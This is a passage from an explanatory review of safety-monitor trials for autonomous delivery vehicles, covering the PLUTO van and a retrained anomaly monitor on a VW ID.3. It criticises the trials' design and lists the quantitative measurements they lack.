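A margin of 1 metre is also quite small. At 20 km/h, PLUTO covers it in 0.18 seconds, so a slightly slower computer could use it up. A wet or icy road could use it up too.

The bigger problem is that the group changed the settings until the test succeeded. This is normal during development, but it means the final runs show only that some settings work for this obstacle on this track. To test whether they work elsewhere, the group would have had to leave the settings unchanged and drive at obstacles of other shapes, heights and colours. The laps without a false alarm have the same weakness, because the group had tuned the noise filter on that track, and there were few of them. If PLUTO drove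 ten laps of 500 metres (the papers give neither number), the absence of false alarms would still be compatible with an average of one needless stop every 1.7 kilometres.

Aniculaesei and colleagues reported one remaining fault themselves. The height cutoff did not always separate the road surface from the points that mattered.

The group tested the camera check by putting cloth in front of the lens, and adjusted the limits for each camera and for outdoor light. The 2025 paper mentions a translucent bag. A cover over the whole lens is easy to detect. A smear across one corner or a low sun would have been a more informative test, because the check could then wrongly accept a poor image or stop the van when the image was still good enough.

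PLUTO never drove the complete parcel round on the track. The group tested individual steps, including the exchange between van and operator, but it is hard to tell how much of the handover they carried out, because the 2025 account of the track tests repeats the planned sequence almost word for word. For example, it describes a helper removing leaves from a lens, although the testers had covered the lens with a bag.

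The parcel company DPD was one of the partners. According to DPD's *VanAssist* (2021), the tests showed that the van needs a control centre for events such as an obscured sensor or a blocked road. The project had chosen to stage these two events, so the tests illustrate the need for an operator but can't show how often one would be needed. At that time, the partners had assessed the van only on a university test site.

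### A parked car in Hamburg

PLUTO's next trial, in 2022 for the LogiSmile project, was more complete. The van drove a delivery route on an enclosed parking site in Hamburg while an audience watched. At each of three delivery points, it stopped and opened its door for a postman to take out a parcel. Between the second and third points, someone had parked a car so close to the route that PLUTO could not pass in full autonomy.

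The cage stopped PLUTO 1 metre from the car and alerted the control room. After looking at the sensor data, the operator permitted limited autonomy. PLUTO then squeezed past the car at reduced speed and drove on to its third delivery. Aslam and colleagues can therefore reasonably claim to have shown the whole sequence on a full-size vehicle, including the alarm, the stop, the operator's decision and the resumed journey.

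They attribute the stop partly to the parked car being a new situation that the developers may not have considered. Nothing on board could have detected that the situation was new, because this version of the cage had no quantitative monitor. PLUTO stopped because there were laser points inside its safe zone, and it would have done so however many parked cars it had encountered before.

The operator's task was also easier than it would be in service. The organisers had placed the obstacle for the demonstration, so the operator presumably knew what was coming. The control room was on the site and received its data over local Wi-Fi, so the trial doesn't show how long delays would be over a mobile network. Aslam and colleagues don't report response times or the number of runs, and even ten successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

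### A poster and a person lying in the road

After Hamburg, the group focused on the vehicle's perception rather than the whole vehicle. In 2024, they tested the comparison between a camera model and a LiDAR model on a miniature car in the laboratory, judging the results scenario by scenario. The SafeWahr project then ran the comparison on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld and added the anomaly monitor. The car's roof box held three LiDARs and four cameras, but for these first tests Aslam and colleagues used only the front LiDAR, one colour camera, a depth camera and a satellite positioning sensor. Both perception models were open source.

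In the function monitor's test, the ID.3 made an emergency stop when the car poster described earlier entered its safe zone.

That was the right reaction, but VanAssist's older and simpler check would probably have produced it too, because it would have stopped the vehicle for the laser points from the box regardless of the camera model's output for the poster. To show the value of comparing models, a trial needs a case where the two checks give different results, such as a low obstacle that the height cutoff removes but the camera model recognises. The trial also lacked a control run with an object that both models detect, such as a real parked car. Without one, a monitor that raised an alarm for everything in the safe zone would have passed.

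To test the anomaly monitor, an actor lay down in the car's path. The monitor flagged the scene, the car stopped, and the system recorded the data. After the perception model was retrained on this recording, it recognised a pedestrian. When the car encountered the same scene again, the monitor raised no alarm and triggered no emergency stop.

### What the retraining shows

This demonstration covers the full cycle that the group had proposed in earlier papers, from an alarm on the road to an improved model in the car. Getting all the steps to work on one vehicle is a real achievement. However, the second encounter was with the scene that the engineers had just added to the training data, and a model could pass such a test in several ways without having learned much about people lying in roads.

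The simplest explanation is that the monitor has stored the images from the recording. If it measures how far each new image is from the nearest training image, that distance falls to almost zero once the same image has been added to the training set. The monitor would also stop raising an alarm if the recording showed a fallen tree. An image of the same person in a different coat, lying at a different angle at dusk, could still be as far from the training images as before.

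A monitor can even go quiet without learning the scene at all. Suppose an autoencoder has 10,000 training images and its threshold is the 99th percentile of their errors. The engineers add 500 frames of the person on the ground, and the network still rebuilds these frames worse than all the others. The threshold now has to leave 1% of 10,500 images above it, which is 105. It therefore falls among the new frames, and the monitor accepts 395 of the 500. It will also accept any other strange object whose error is below the new threshold. (Aslam and colleagues name autoencoders as one of their methods but don't explain how they set the threshold.)

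The perception model and the monitor also have to improve together. Aslam and colleagues report that retraining the perception model stopped the alarm, but a monitor with its own network needs an update too. If the monitor learns to accept people on the ground before the perception model can reliably detect them, the update removes a warning that is still needed.

In the second encounter, a person was still in front of the car. The anomaly monitor did not trigger, so someone or something else would have had to stop the car, presumably the ordinary driving software once it had identified the pedestrian. The paper reports the correct label and the absence of an emergency stop, but not what the car did next, which is the result that matters most for the pedestrian's safety.

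A better test would use recordings of, say, 20 people lying in different places. The engineers would train the model on ten of them and test it on the other ten. They should divide the recordings by person and place, because neighbouring frames of one recording are nearly identical, and splitting them would put near-copies of the training frames in the test. They would also need to test scenes that the monitor should still flag, such as an injured deer, and repeat all the earlier tests in case the retraining had made the model worse at something else.

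### Later trials and other groups

A European research consortium has since demonstrated autonomous delivery in real traffic on a public road near Braunschweig's research airport, on March 22, 2024, according to TU Braunschweig's *Autonomous rendezvous for effective last-mile parcel delivery*. It is unclear whether the dependability cage was running. Even if it was, a successful drive counts as evidence for a monitor only if someone records the monitor's alarms and checks what it missed. Aslam and colleagues' 2026 paper still lists tests on public roads as future work.

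Another group, Borg and others, combined the two kinds of check in SMIRK, a driver assistance system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe its "safety cage" as using a learned detector to compare camera images of possible pedestrians with the training data, and rules to reject detections that contradict the laws of physics. The output is a decision about whether a collision is imminent, so there is no remote operator or handover. Another project monitored the sensors of delivery robots, but Aslam and colleagues report that it could not reconfigure the robot when something serious went wrong. No published vehicle trial appears to have combined a behaviour check and a novelty check with handover to a person.

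### The missing measurements

All of these trials were qualitative. They show that an alarm can lead to a stop and, in Hamburg, that a stop can lead to a successful handover. But anyone deciding whether to put such a vehicle on a street would need quantitative results.

The first is the rate of needless stops per kilometre. The group would have to drive about 3,000 kilometres without a needless stop to claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is at most one per 1,000 kilometres. At an average of 30 km/h, that would take 100 hours, which seems feasible for a funded project.

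Misses are harder to measure, partly because the cage starts recording only when a monitor raises an alarm, so it doesn't record a hazard that both monitors miss. To find these misses, the group would have to record continuously or at random moments and have people review the recordings. Aslam and colleagues put the output of the SafeWahr sensors at about 33.3 gigabytes per kilometre, so recording continuously for 3,000 kilometres would produce about 100 terabytes. Staged hazards are a less laborious supplement, provided that the people who tune the monitor don't know them in advance.

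The trials also lack timings. A useful report would give separate times until the monitor raises its alarm, the brakes take effect and the vehicle stops, with the slowest cases as well as the averages. For the fallback to laser clusters, it would also have to state how long the planner goes without a valid object list during the switch.

Handover tests should include situations where the operator ought to refuse limited autonomy, because an operator who always permits it would have passed in Hamburg. If the obstacle were sometimes a dustbin and sometimes a child crouching behind one, the share of correct decisions would begin to measure the operator's judgement. It would also help to repeat some runs with the cage switched off and a soft dummy as the obstacle, to find out how often the driving software stops by itself.

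### Which parts have run together

Mauritz ran both monitors together only on replayed recordings. In the later trials, alarms could affect a moving vehicle's behavior, but each trial tested only one of the monitors.

The car park recordings would allow a first joint test of the monitors without another drive. Engineers could play the poster scene through the anomaly monitor and the scene with the person on the ground through the function monitor. If the camera and LiDAR models both missed the person, the function monitor would find no conflict, and this would be an example of one monitor detecting a problem that the other missed. If the anomaly monitor flagged the poster and the car fell back to laser clusters, the rule-based method could fit a rectangle to the box and report a vehicle, repeating the camera model's mistake.

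The table covers the trials with full-size cars and vans.

| Trial | Behaviour or perception check | Check for unfamiliar scenes | Reaction of the vehicle | Handover to a remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritz's motorway recordings | Yes | Yes | None (replayed data) | None |
| VanAssist, PLUTO in Braunschweig | Yes | No | Emergency stop | Tested in separate steps |
| LogiSmile, PLUTO in Hamburg | Yes | No | Emergency stop, then limited autonomy | Yes |
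| SafeWahr, poster on a box | Yes | Not evaluated in this test | Emergency stop | None reported |
| SafeWahr, person on the ground, first encounter | Not evaluated in this test | Yes | Emergency stop | None reported |
| SafeWahr, same scene after retraining | Not evaluated in this test | Yes, no alarm | No emergency stop | None reported |
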